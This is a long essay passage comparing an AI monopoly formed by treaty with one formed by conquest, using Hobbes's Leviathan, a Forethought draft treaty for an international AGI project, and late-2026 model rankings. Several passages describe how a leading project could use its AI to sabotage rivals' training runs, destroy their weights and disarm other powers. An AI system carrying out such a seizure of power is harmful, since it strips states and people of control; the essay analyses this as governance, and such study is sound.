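# AI monopoly by agreement versus AI monopoly by conquest

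## Two ways a single holder of advanced AI could arise

An AI monopoly exists when only one body can build or run the most advanced AI and can stop others from doing so. It could arise by agreement, if the main rivals consented to pool their projects or give them up. It could also arise by conquest, if one actor outran, disabled or subdued its rivals without their consent, whether or not anyone shed blood. In 1651 the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes drew much the same distinction between states formed when people agree with one another to obey a ruler and states formed when a ruler already has people in his power.

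A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. A monopolist would therefore have to keep its own weights from leaking and prevent anyone else from training an equally capable model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights.

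Most writing on the subject concerns AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks as well as skilled humans. Forethought, a research organisation, has used two stricter definitions. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* requires AGI to match the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also requires it to do the work more cheaply than humans at any level of expertise. The difference would matter to anyone drafting a treaty about AGI, who has to settle when AGI has arrived (Forethought would leave that to an expert committee if necessary). Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

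### A treaty and a runaway lead

In one scenario, governments and laboratories sign a treaty that puts all frontier development in a single project. Forethought has drafted such a treaty in plain English. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The members would ban frontier training runs outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work inside it.

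The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most matters alone. Releasing a model's weights, or changing the basic aims the project trains into its AI, would take a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Each founder would keep a piece of the encrypted weights, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI and a share of the equity. Those that kept training them would lose AI-related trade. Forethought offers this as a best guess and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but the design gives a fair picture of what an agreed monopoly might look like on paper.

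In the other scenario, there is no agreement. One project reaches AGI first and uses its systems to improve AI. Progress becomes very fast, in what is called an intelligence explosion, and other governments understand what has happened too late to stop it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists what the first project to build superintelligence might be able to do: automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and keep others from building superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely is called a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought calls the list speculative and says bottlenecks might instead slow the leader until its competitors caught up.

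These scenarios are extremes, and much of what could happen lies between them. They are useful to compare because both leave one body with the most advanced AI and everyone else without it, but only in the treaty scenario did the others agree to that.

### Hobbes's two commonwealths

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in the aftermath of the English civil wars. He starts from a condition in which no power stands over people to keep them in awe. He calls this a condition of war, even without constant fighting, because people cannot count on one another when nobody will punish a broken promise. A covenant, for Hobbes, is a binding agreement in which one party trusts another to perform later, and he writes that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words." Someone who would gladly keep the peace cannot safely do so while others might break it, and so relies on his own strength.

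In chapter 17, Hobbes considers and rejects some less drastic remedies. A pact among a few people fails because, when numbers are small, a small addition to either side is enough to win, and that invites attack. An alliance for a single war fails because the allies' interests diverge once the common enemy is gone, and they fight one another. He concludes that everyone must confer their power on one person or assembly, the sovereign, and agree to treat the sovereign's acts as their own. Each subject promises this to every other subject, on condition that the other does the same, but the sovereign promises nothing to any of them.

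At the end of the chapter Hobbes names two ways of getting such a sovereign. People may "agree amongst themselves" to submit to someone, voluntarily, in the confidence that he will protect them against everybody else. This is a commonwealth by institution. Or a man may obtain submission by force, as when a conqueror subdues his enemies in war and spares their lives on condition that they obey. This is a commonwealth by acquisition. Hobbes went on to hold that both kinds of ruler have the same rights, a claim that most modern readers resist. The two routes have rough counterparts in AI:

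| | Commonwealth by institution | Agreed monopoly | Commonwealth by acquisition | Conquered monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the parties are | Individuals | Governments and laboratories with frontier projects | A victor and those in his power | A leading project and the rivals it has beaten |
| What they give up | The right to govern themselves | Their separate frontier projects | The right to govern themselves, in exchange for their lives | Any means of building or running rival AI |
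| Whom they fear | One another | One another, and perhaps the AI | The victor | The leader |
| Who ends up in control | The person or assembly they chose | A joint body in which members vote | The victor | The leader |

### Where the fit is poor

Hobbes's parties are individuals, while the parties here are states and companies, but he thought fear works on states in the same way. He writes that cities and kingdoms enlarge their dominions for their own security and try to subdue or weaken their neighbours "by open force, and secret arts". But he did not conclude that kings need a king above them. In chapter 13 he remarks that rulers in a standing posture of war still protect the industry of their subjects, so rivalry between states does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government. A state can survive for centuries without a superior, far longer than a lone person could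 survive in Hobbes's condition of war.

The comparison depends partly on whether advanced AI would remove that cushion. Forethought thinks it might, because countries that believed AGI was near, with superintelligence to follow, would see that they risked total disempowerment if someone else got there first. They would then be much more like Hobbes's individuals, and might accept bargains they would now reject out of hand. If progress is slower and advantages spread to competitors, states could remain rivals without a common ruler, and the analogy would be much weaker.

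The parties to a treaty like Forethought's would also give up much less than Hobbes's subjects do. They would surrender their frontier projects but keep their armies, courts and taxes, and they would hold shutdown switches and pieces of the weights. Hobbes rejected such conditional grants of power because there would be no judge to settle a dispute over the conditions, and the parties would be back to settling it by force. By his reasoning, a project that its members can switch off is still an alliance rather than a sovereign. The members may want exactly that, but it leaves them exposed to the troubles he thought alliances could not escape.

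Laboratories are a different case because they already operate under governments. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google merged their AI work tomorrow, the merged company might come close to a monopoly, but it would still pay taxes, obey courts and depend on a state for protection. It would become something like a sovereign only if it grew too powerful for that state to control. Forethought rates a private company as the least likely kind of project to become a de facto world government, because its government starts with far greater hard power, can watch what the company does, and can take control by force once the danger is clear. That argument is strong as long as the government notices in time, which it might not if the company's AI improved quickly and quietly enough.

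A government might also force its own companies into one project. Hastings-Woodhouse analyses this scenario for the United States, where a congressional advisory commission called in 2024 for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. One possible legal route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires. The Act also gives the president authority over the distribution of essential materials and facilities. By taking up the necessary computing power, the government could in effect ban frontier training anywhere else without formally nationalising any company. The text of the Act appears to allow this, but lawyers and officials could still contest whether it would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

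Forced consolidation of this kind is not conquest in Hobbes's terms, though it looks like it from inside the companies. The companies are already subjects, and a sovereign that decides what the common defence requires is exercising a power it already had. Consolidation would not produce an AI monopoly by itself, since laboratories in other countries could carry on. For China, a single American project would be a stronger rival. That project might win outright, or it might make a treaty easier by reducing the number of parties who have to sign. Forethought expects governments to step in anyway if a private company gets close to AGI, and worries that a project created this way would be hasty and would leave other countries out.

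The two routes can also occur together, which is probably the most important complication. Forethought's draft treaty encourages China to join but does not make it a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse. If China stayed out, the nine founders would have an agreement among themselves while competing with China. Forethought notes that a coalition would be harder to hold in check than a single country, because it would have more hard power, might contain the whole chip supply chain, and would face fewer potential adversaries. So a union that its members entered freely could end up conquering everyone else, and the resulting monopoly may count as agreed for members but not for outsiders.

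### The frontier in late 2026

No AI monopoly of either kind exists at present. Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many developers and combines the results in an Intelligence Index, reported on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives the leader's score as 65, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Fable 5.2 took the lead from Google's model in November, and Artificial Analysis had Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first in September, so three companies have held or shared the top position within about three months.

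The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into its own capability scale, also found that the leading developers were closely matched. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, with Google closer to the front than at any time since February. They also reported that the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This lag matters for monopoly because a leader would have to stay ahead of both its known competitors and everyone who can run a downloaded model.

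No company has clearly built AGI either. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, including the two at the top of its index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). All of these comparisons mostly cover models that companies have chosen to release, and a laboratory could be holding back something much stronger. Still, the public evidence points to a close race among a few developers, and in that situation a monopoly could arise by agreement or by conquest.

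None of this settles whether an AI monopoly is desirable. Forethought tentatively favours an international project, partly because a monopoly would let its holder slow down at dangerous moments. But it lists bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power among its main hesitations, and treats regulated private enterprise as a real alternative. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralising AGI development is a good idea. Even someone who thinks every AI monopoly would be a disaster could want to know which kind would be worse.

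The two routes may differ in legitimacy, stability and conduct. Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the power to do so, and the question is whether the rivals' consent would give a monopoly formed by agreement a right that a conqueror lacks. Stability depends on whether members or outsiders could break up or seize the monopoly once it existed. The questions about conduct are what the holder would be likely to do with its power and whether that would depend on how it gained the power.

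## Hobbes's argument that both routes give the same right to rule

Hobbes answers the question of legitimacy by claiming that a ruler who takes power by conquest has the same rights as one who gains it by agreement, but only if the conquered people submit to him. He built the argument over four chapters of *Leviathan* and returned to it in the book's closing pages. He begins with whether a promise made out of fear is binding.

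### Why a promise made in fear still binds

Hobbes takes this up in chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*. Where no common power exists, everyone has a right to everything, even to other people's bodies, because anything might help them stay alive. People escape this condition by giving up part of that right through promises. Hobbes thinks anyone who does this voluntarily is seeking some good for himself, and staying alive is a good.

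Hobbes gives the example of a man who promises an enemy a ransom of money or service in exchange for his life. Hobbes says he has to pay, because each side gets something, as in any other bargain, and without a government no law forbids the payment. He says the same of a weak prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one out of fear, and even of a man who promises money to a robber, although the civil law may release that man from his promise. His general rule is that whatever I may lawfully do without being obliged to, I may lawfully promise to do out of fear, and "what I lawfully covenant, I cannot lawfully break."

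The ransom promise seems to bind, despite Hobbes's view that covenants without the sword are only words, because the captor has already done his part. Hobbes says that when two people with no common power over them each promise to do something later, any reasonable suspicion voids the covenant, because whoever went first would put himself at the other's mercy. The captor has already spared the prisoner's life, so the prisoner has nothing left to be suspicious about. Hobbes adds that a fear can void a covenant only if it comes from something new that happened after the promise. The prisoner was already afraid when he promised, so that fear does not excuse him.

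Hobbes can say this because he defines liberty, in chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, as the absence of external obstacles to motion. A man who throws his goods into the sea because he fears the ship will sink acts freely, since he could have kept them. By this definition, a locked door takes away a person's freedom but a threat does not. Hobbes's treatment of prisoners depends on this distinction, though most people would say that both take away freedom.

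### Two kinds of fear and one set of rights

Hobbes compares the two routes in chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*. He says the only difference is that people who choose a ruler do so because they fear one another, while people who submit to a victor do so because they fear him. He then argues that fear does not make a promise void. If it did, nobody in any commonwealth would owe obedience, because people entered every commonwealth out of fear.

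So an opponent who rejects the conqueror's title because it rests on fear must reject every other government's title too, unless he argues that it matters who caused the fear. He could say that a promise to a neighbour in the face of a shared danger is different from a promise to the man holding the sword. Hobbes would reply that the obligation comes from the promiser's own act, which is free in both cases. John Locke and David Hume later disputed mainly whether that reply is good enough.

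Hobbes next lists the rights that he considers the same in both kinds of commonwealth:

- Nobody can transfer the ruler's power to someone else without his consent, and he cannot forfeit it.
- His subjects cannot accuse him of injuring them, and they cannot punish him.
- He judges what is necessary for peace and which doctrines people may teach.
- He is the only legislator and the highest judge of disputes, and he decides when to make war and peace.
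- He chooses the magistrates, counsellors, commanders and other officers, and settles rewards, punishments and honours.

Hobbes refers back to chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, for his reasons. One is that the ruler's acts count as his subjects' own, so a subject who complains about the ruler is complaining about himself. Another is that the purpose of the arrangement is peace and defence, and whoever has a right to the end has a right to the means. Neither reason depends on how the ruler came to power. Hobbes gives the example of a monarch who rules one nation because its people chose him and another because he conquered it. If he demands more from the second nation because he conquered it, he has misunderstood what sovereignty is.

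Hobbes's argument strengthens the conqueror's claim to rule, but it also means that people who set up a ruler by their own votes have no more recourse against him than people who surrendered to him. If an agreed AI monopoly were a sovereign in Hobbes's sense, a country that had helped to found it would have no better ground for leaving than a country that had surrendered to it. Forethought's draft treaty would give its founders such recourse, so the project would not be a sovereign and Hobbes's claim of equal rights would not apply to it.

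Not everyone consents when a commonwealth begins by agreement, either. Hobbes lets the majority choose the ruler, and anyone who voted against the choice must accept it or the others may justly destroy him. A person who never joined the assembly must also submit or remain in the condition of war, where anyone may kill him without injustice. Hobbes says this holds whether or not anybody asked for his consent. In AI, the nearest equivalent to this person is a country outside a founding coalition. On Hobbes's account, it could only accept the coalition's decisions or stay its enemy, which is close to the choice a conqueror would offer it.

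### Victory by itself gives no right

Hobbes bases a conqueror's right to rule on the consent of the defeated. In the original 1651 edition, the passage appears in *Of Dominion Paternall and Despoticall* under the heading "Not By The Victory, But By The Consent Of The Vanquished". A beaten man owes the victor obedience because he submitted, not because he lost.

Hobbes explains this by contrasting a servant with a captive. A captive is someone whom the victor keeps in prison or in chains while deciding what to do with him. He has no obligation to his master, and Hobbes says he may "justly" break out and kill him or carry him off. If he works, he does it to avoid cruelty, not out of duty. A man becomes a servant only when he promises to obey, not to run away and not to do violence to his master, and the master in return trusts him with the liberty of his body. A soldier who merely surrenders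 has made no bargain for his life, so the victor may still kill him. His life is secure, and his service due, only once the victor has let him go about freely.

At the end of *Leviathan*, in *A Review, and Conclusion*, Hobbes defines conquest as acquiring the right of sovereignty by victory. The victor acquires this right when people submit, so someone who is killed in the fighting or put in chains is "overcome, but not conquered". Hobbes notes that the Romans said they had pacified a province when its people had promised to do what Rome commanded.

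Submission improves a person's position only a little. The master may use the servant's goods, labour and children as he thinks fit, and if he kills or imprisons the servant for disobedience, the servant cannot claim to have been wronged. But the servant keeps a few rights that no one can give up. In chapter 14 Hobbes says that a promise not to defend oneself against force is always void. In chapter 21 he adds that a subject may refuse an order to kill himself, and that a person in bonds may escape by any means he can, so a servant may try to escape even when his master had the right to imprison him.

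The Review also addresses when a person becomes the conqueror's subject, an urgent question for people who had just lived through a civil war. An ordinary subject may submit once his means of life are within the enemy's guards and garrisons, because his old ruler no longer protects him. A soldier may not submit while his own side keeps an army in the field and supplies him. Hobbes argues that submitting does not help the enemy, since a conqueror takes only part of the property of those who submit but all the property of those who refuse. A person can submit without saying so, by living openly under the conqueror's protection, but someone who lives there in secret risks being treated as a spy.

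Hobbes says in chapter 21 that subjects owe a ruler obedience only as long as he has the power to protect them, because no covenant can take away a person's right to protect himself when nobody else can. This limit applies both to a conqueror to whom people submitted and to a ruler whom they chose.

### What the ruler promises in return

The two routes do differ in form. An instituted ruler makes no promises, so he cannot break the covenant. Hobbes argues that the ruler could not promise anything to the people as a whole, because they are not yet a single party that could receive a promise. Separate promises to each of them would be worthless once he ruled, since any act they called a breach would already be their own act.

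A victor, by contrast, receives the promise directly from each person he has beaten. In the Review Hobbes says that the people "contract with the victor", promising obedience in return for life and liberty. That sounds like a deal the victor could break, and if he could, chapter 18's argument that a ruler can never forfeit his power would not carry over to conquest as neatly as Hobbes supposes. The best repair is probably to say that the victor performs his side at once, by sparing people and letting them go. He then owes nothing further, and they have authorised whatever he does next. Hobbes does not put it quite this way, but something like it seems necessary if both routes are to give the same rights.

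The difference in form also affects who is wronged when someone breaks the deal. According to Hobbes, subjects who depose an instituted ruler commit two injustices, because they break their promises to one another and take from the ruler what is his. People who submitted separately to a conqueror have promised nothing to one another. If several countries had each surrendered to the same AI project and one of them secretly resumed training frontier models, it would be breaking its promise only to the project, whereas a country that cheated on a treaty would be breaking its promise to all the other members.

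### Beginnings that conscience could not justify

Hobbes did not think that conquerors usually had a just cause. He writes in the Review that hardly any state began in a way that "can in conscience be justified". He also warns conquerors that it is a mistake to require people to approve of their past actions as well as to obey in future. If the right of the kings of England depended on the goodness of William the Conqueror's cause, he says, there might be no duty of obedience left anywhere. A king who defends his title by defending the war that won it also gives an argument to every successful rebel who comes after him.

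Hobbes therefore separates the question of whether someone acted well in gaining power from the question of whether people now living under that power have a duty to obey. If he is right, a person who has submitted to an AI company's monopoly could believe the company behaved abominably in gaining it and still have a duty to obey. Likewise, if a stronger country bullied others into signing a treaty, they could fairly complain about its conduct but would still be bound by what they signed.

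### Two leaders put to the test

Suppose an AI project gains a decisive strategic advantage and offers terms to the governments it has beaten. They must shut down their frontier training, open their data centres to inspectors, and obey the project from then on. In return, the project will protect them and let them keep their lives and freedom of movement. The governments sign, and the project leaves them at liberty.

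This is a commonwealth by acquisition, or very close to one. The rival governments were in the project's power and gained something by submitting. They made an express promise, and the project trusted them afterwards. Their fear when they signed does not excuse them from keeping it. If they promised to obey in everything, the project has every right on Hobbes's list and they have become its subjects.

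If the states that signed promised only to stop training frontier models, they look more like Hobbes's weaker prince who accepts a bad peace. They must keep the peace, but they remain sovereign at home and may return to war if a new and just cause of fear arises. The project's superior strength would not be such a cause, because they knew about it when they signed. Evidence that the project planned to seize their territory probably would be. Hobbes thought the rights of sovereignty could not be divided for long, so he might have expected such a limited arrangement to end in full subjection or another war.

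A laboratory could not submit to a foreign project on its own, because it already owes obedience to a government and Hobbes holds that an earlier covenant voids a later one. It would be free to submit only if its government had lost the power to protect it. If the government itself submits, the laboratory and everyone else in the country become subjects of the foreign project too. This follows from chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, where a defeated monarch who becomes the victor's subject takes his own subjects with him. The citizens have no vote, which raises the question of whose consent ought to count.

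Now suppose the project makes its rivals no offer. Its AI systems corrupt their training runs, destroy the copies of their weights and disable their data centres whenever a rival tries to start again. The project has an AI monopoly, but it demands nothing from them and accepts no promises.

By Hobbes's test, this project has overcome its rivals but not conquered them, so they are its captives and not its subjects. They owe it no obedience and do no wrong if they rebuild in secret, sabotage it or attack it. Hobbes would not call the project's actions unjust either, since without a common power everyone has a right to everything. The two sides are still at war, even if nobody has been hurt. The project would also have no claim on the rivals' citizens. Hobbes says that when a victor holds a monarch prisoner without having obtained his submission, the monarch's subjects should go on obeying the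 magistrates he appointed.

The comparison with prisoners is imperfect because Hobbes's captive is in a cell or in chains, while the ministers and engineers of a disabled country would walk around freely, having lost only the ability to build one kind of machine. If the project also defended them against other enemies and they lived openly under its protection, Hobbes might say that they had submitted without being asked to. If it kept them weak and otherwise ignored them, there would be no protection for them to accept.

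For Hobbes, there is little difference in the right to rule between a project that leads by agreement and one that leads by conquest. A project that disabled its rivals could make them its subjects by asking them to promise to obey and then trusting them with their liberty. Many readers will think that so small a step cannot create a duty to obey, and they may be right. But the requirement of trust still matters. A project that could watch every data centre in the world and shut down any of them at will would have little need to trust anyone, and it might never ask for the promises on which, according to Hobbes, its right to rule would depend.

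### What scholars dispute

Scholars disagree about how seriously Hobbes took the idea of founding a state by agreement. The political theorist Paul Sagar argues in *Of Mushrooms and Method* that Hobbes thought states really arise by acquisition. Hobbes wrote elsewhere that the great monarchies, including England, France and Spain, grew out of small families through war. Sagar also finds the founding assembly implausible on Hobbes's own assumptions, because people as suspicious as Hobbes describes would not trust one another long enough to hold it. The ruler they chose would also need overwhelming force at once to stop the losing side from leaving, with no obvious source for it. Sagar concludes that Hobbes used the story of institution to promote peace, presenting the most attractive version of his theory first so that readers would accept that submission to a conqueror also rests on consent.

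Sagar has good evidence about the history, since Hobbes says explicitly where the great kingdoms came from. Hobbes's motive for putting institution first is less certain, and Sagar allows that the story of institution is still useful because it shows why authority depends on the consent of the ruled. Sagar also points out how little Hobbes means by consent. In the same chapter where he discusses conquest, Hobbes bases a parent's authority on the child's consent, and Sagar objects that young children cannot consent in any plausible sense.

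If Sagar is right, Hobbes would have seen an AI monopoly by conquest as the normal case and a treaty as close to a thought experiment. But the practical objections are weaker for AI. The parties to a treaty would be governments, which already have armies, courts and long experience of making agreements with countries they distrust. They would not have to create a power to enforce the treaty from nothing, but they would have to agree on who should use it.

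In *Sovereignty as a Vocation in Hobbes's Leviathan* (2024), J. Matthew Hoye reads the same chapters and concludes that the two routes are quite different. He objects to the common view that institution and conquest are equivalent because both rest on fear, which he calls the insignificant distinction axiom. He notes that people who institute a ruler fear everyone except the person they choose, whom they must be able to trust. Hoye finds a description of this person in chapter 12 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes writes that founders of religions need a reputation for wisdom, sincerity and love. In *On J. Matthew Hoye*, a reply to critics, he calls the distinction fundamental and says that Hobbes holds to it firmly.

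The point about whom people fear is a good one that many readers overlook. Some of Hoye's other evidence is less convincing. He uses a passage in chapter 14 to connect institution with the fear of God and conquest with the fear of other men. But that passage is about what might make people keep their promises before there is a government, and Hobbes ends the chapter by saying that an oath to God adds nothing to the obligation. In any case, Hoye's argument is mainly about how a state comes into being and what sort of person can found one. Hobbes could agree with all of it and still say that the two rulers have the same rights afterwards.

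Hoye's reading suggests that an AI monopoly is really agreed only if its members put in charge a body they do not themselves fear. Under Forethought's draft, the other founders might reasonably fear the United States, which would have a majority of the votes. The draft gives them a share in control of the weights and data centres partly to reassure them. Without such safeguards, joining could be hard to distinguish from submitting to the strongest member on good terms.

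The historian Quentin Skinner started another dispute, over how *Leviathan* relates to the politics of its time. After the execution of Charles I, the new English republic required men to swear an oath of loyalty known as the Engagement. *Hobbes and Ecclesiastical Politics in the Conjuncture of the English Revolution* (McCarthy, 2023) recounts that the government demanded the oath from nearly every literate man in October 1649 and from every man over eighteen in January 1650. Many of them had sworn allegiance to the king. Hobbes later boasted that his book had persuaded "a thousand gentlemen" to obey the new government conscientiously. In articles from 1965 and 1966, Skinner placed Hobbes among the writers who defended obedience to whoever actually held power.

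According to Collins (2009), in *Quentin Skinner's Hobbes and the Neo-Republican Project*, the philosopher Howard Warrender complained that Skinner had reduced a classic of political philosophy to a tract for its times. Skinner later modified his position. Collins recommends Kinch Hoekstra's 2004 chapter on what Hoekstra calls the de facto turn in Hobbes's political philosophy as a guide to the whole debate and to Skinner's changes of mind.

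Much of the disagreement is about whether power and protection are enough to create a duty to obey, or whether people must also submit. Hobbes's words in the Review favour submission, since he says that a man becomes a subject when he consents. But he accepts such slight signs of consent that the two views differ little in practice. They differ most over people who are protected without ever having agreed to it. If an AI project disabled its rivals and then protected them from every other enemy, the first view implies that the rivals would owe it obedience from that moment. On the second view, they would owe it nothing and could go on trying to bring it down until they did something that showed they had accepted its rule.

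## The case for a monopoly made by agreement

Hobbes's reasoning gives an agreed monopoly no better title to rule than a conquered one. The people who propose one today argue mostly from its likely results. They think rivals would reach superintelligence more safely by pooling their work than by racing. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by the philosopher William MacAskill, written for Forethought. He calls it Intelsat for AGI, after the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites.

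### What the single project is for

MacAskill's main argument is that a company or government in a race cannot easily pause when something looks dangerous, because its competitors may carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. MIRI regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, six forecasters similarly expect the winner of a race to have only a small lead and not to slow down voluntarily.

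A project with no competitors could stop development without a rival overtaking it. MacAskill thinks the need to stop would be greatest during an intelligence explosion, and that even pausing "for a few months at a time" could be very valuable. A monopoly could also choose which abilities to develop first, delay dangerous military uses, and ban some of them outright. Its model weights would be easier to protect.

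The plan would gain this time by first speeding up. MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it gets decisively ahead. He accepts that AGI would then arrive sooner and says he would gladly make that trade for more control over its development. The trade is good only if the project does slow down once it is ahead and its researchers can use the extra months to make the systems safe. Scher and colleagues doubt the second condition, arguing that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, larger training runs would bring the problem closer without helping to solve it.

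The second aim is to keep any one country from controlling superintelligence and so reduce the risk of a world dictatorship. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies to a single democracy for two reasons. First, each member would fear losing power to the others and would insist on checks. Second, few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random. The second reason applies only if the median leader has some power. In MacAskill's design the United States could settle most matters alone, so on those matters the world would still rely on one leader.

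The project also has to give outsiders a reason not to interfere with it. Besides cheap AI and a share of the equity, countries that stopped frontier training would get a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. MacAskill hopes this would discourage them from stealing weights, spying or racing. The offer is generous to a country with no frontier project to give up, but much less so to China, which has about a sixth of the world's people and would receive less than 1% of the equity under the formula for countries in good standing.

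### Intelsat for AGI in detail

The nine founders are the five English-speaking countries that share intelligence and four that are essential to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance in chipmaking, to improve the chance that China will join later. He concedes that so small a group is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. Votes follow equity, which the treaty divides like this:

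| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally between countries and half by population | Probably not, unless they are members |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23% | Countries only; companies and individuals get profits but no votes |

Under the draft treaty, a simple majority settles ordinary questions, but major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include releasing weights, setting limits on the AI's basic aims, choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, excluding a would-be member, deciding whether a country is in good standing, and amending the treaty. The limits on the AI's aims should prevent anyone from making it loyal to a single country or person.

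With 52 points out of 100, the United States always has a simple majority, and the other members can never pass anything against it. At the start it would also have two-thirds of the vote on its own, because only the founders would hold votes, and 52 of their 67 points is about 78%. It would keep two-thirds unless other countries bought more than 11 of the 23 points on sale, which would bring the voting total above 78. That might never happen if companies bought most of those points.

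The real check on the United States would be a separate rule, in the main text of the proposal, that two-thirds of the founders must also agree to a major decision. That is six of the nine, so the United States would need five partners, and any four of the others could block a decision. The four chip-supply countries could do so by themselves, and so could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

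The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this rule out and requires only two-thirds of the votes for an amendment, so the United States could at first amend the treaty alone. MacAskill presumably did not intend this, since he says he wants meaningful constraints on American power in the most important decisions. A government negotiating from his draft would want to put the rule back.

The founders can use their consent only to block decisions. If eight founders wanted to pause training and the United States did not, they could not win a vote on it. They could still rely on the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote to adopt, or on the shutdown switches in the data centres. The United States would therefore usually hold the power to slow down, which is the main benefit of the monopoly.

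MacAskill's plan deliberately leaves most decisions to the United States. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that other countries can secure most of the benefits of an international project by influencing a fairly small number of decisions. This arrangement also makes the plan more acceptable in the United States and keeps it from getting stuck in bureaucracy.

The ban on outside development is also narrower than it sounds. Members could still train a model using more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, if the project approved and they accepted oversight to verify that they were not giving the model any meaningful ability to automate AI research. The project could move the threshold as methods improved. Companies could go on building models for medicine or forecasting, say, while only the project built AI that could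 build better AI. Forethought is unsure whether anyone can separate the ability to automate AI research from other abilities in practice. If not, the project would have to choose between a much broader ban and a weaker monopoly.

The members would have to replace the treaty with a permanent arrangement within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. MacAskill wants to avoid locking in major decisions, and a temporary treaty gives excluded countries some hope of a better deal. But the members would negotiate the permanent arrangement after the project had built AGI, when the project might be far stronger than everyone outside it. Someone who worries about American control should probably care as much about what happens when the treaty ends as about the initial voting shares.

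### Why anyone would sign

The United States would have to accept limits on a technology in which it already leads, but MacAskill argues that it would give up little and gain a monopoly it largely controlled. Other members would share the cost, which matters because he expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help a shared project than one that left their own countries powerless. Chip-supplying countries could promise the project first claim on advanced chips and refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement. MacAskill also lists threats that the chip suppliers might make if the United States went ahead alone.

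The other founders have a simpler reason to join. If the alternative is an American project that excludes them, even a small share of control is better than none.

How strong these reasons are depends on how much leaders expect AI to matter. If they expect it to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, saving money would be one of the better arguments for joining. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they would accept much larger sacrifices. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they probably won't. A treaty might therefore become possible only when there is little time left to write it. He suggests that a few other democracies agree among themselves in advance and then approach the United States as a group, which would also improve their bargaining position.

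### MacAskill's comparison with the alternatives

MacAskill compares his project with three alternatives: a US-only government project, regulated private companies, and a global project led by the United Nations.

| Compared with | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | It limits the power of any one country, has more legitimacy, is more likely to share benefits, and might have a larger lead | More bureaucracy, which could mean falling behind or making bad mistakes; more people to keep secrets |
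| Regulated private companies | It is more likely to hold a monopoly and so reduce racing, and governments could improve security | It concentrates power, which someone could abuse, and may reduce innovation |
| A UN-led project | It is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian countries, and is less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council | It has less legitimacy and is less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

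He doubts the international project most when he compares it with well-regulated private companies. That makes sense, because several competing companies already spread power among themselves, while his project would concentrate power and then try to divide it by votes and locks. The case for an agreed monopoly is much stronger if the realistic alternative is one government building AGI alone.

The comparison with the UN shows that the plan gains feasibility by accepting the risk of a race between the coalition and China. Such a race would bring back the pressure that the monopoly was meant to remove, and the coalition would enter it with larger training runs. MacAskill hopes that a big enough lead would still leave room to slow down, but a small lead over China might not.

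MacAskill wrote the proposal as a work in progress and did not plan to continue that line of research. He thinks such plans are worth having ready in case political opinion shifts suddenly, a more modest claim than that governments should sign his treaty now.

### Merging the laboratories

Companies could pool their work without any treaty between states. OpenAI promised something like this in its 2018 charter. It wrote that it feared a race late in the development of AGI that would leave no time for adequate safety precautions. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

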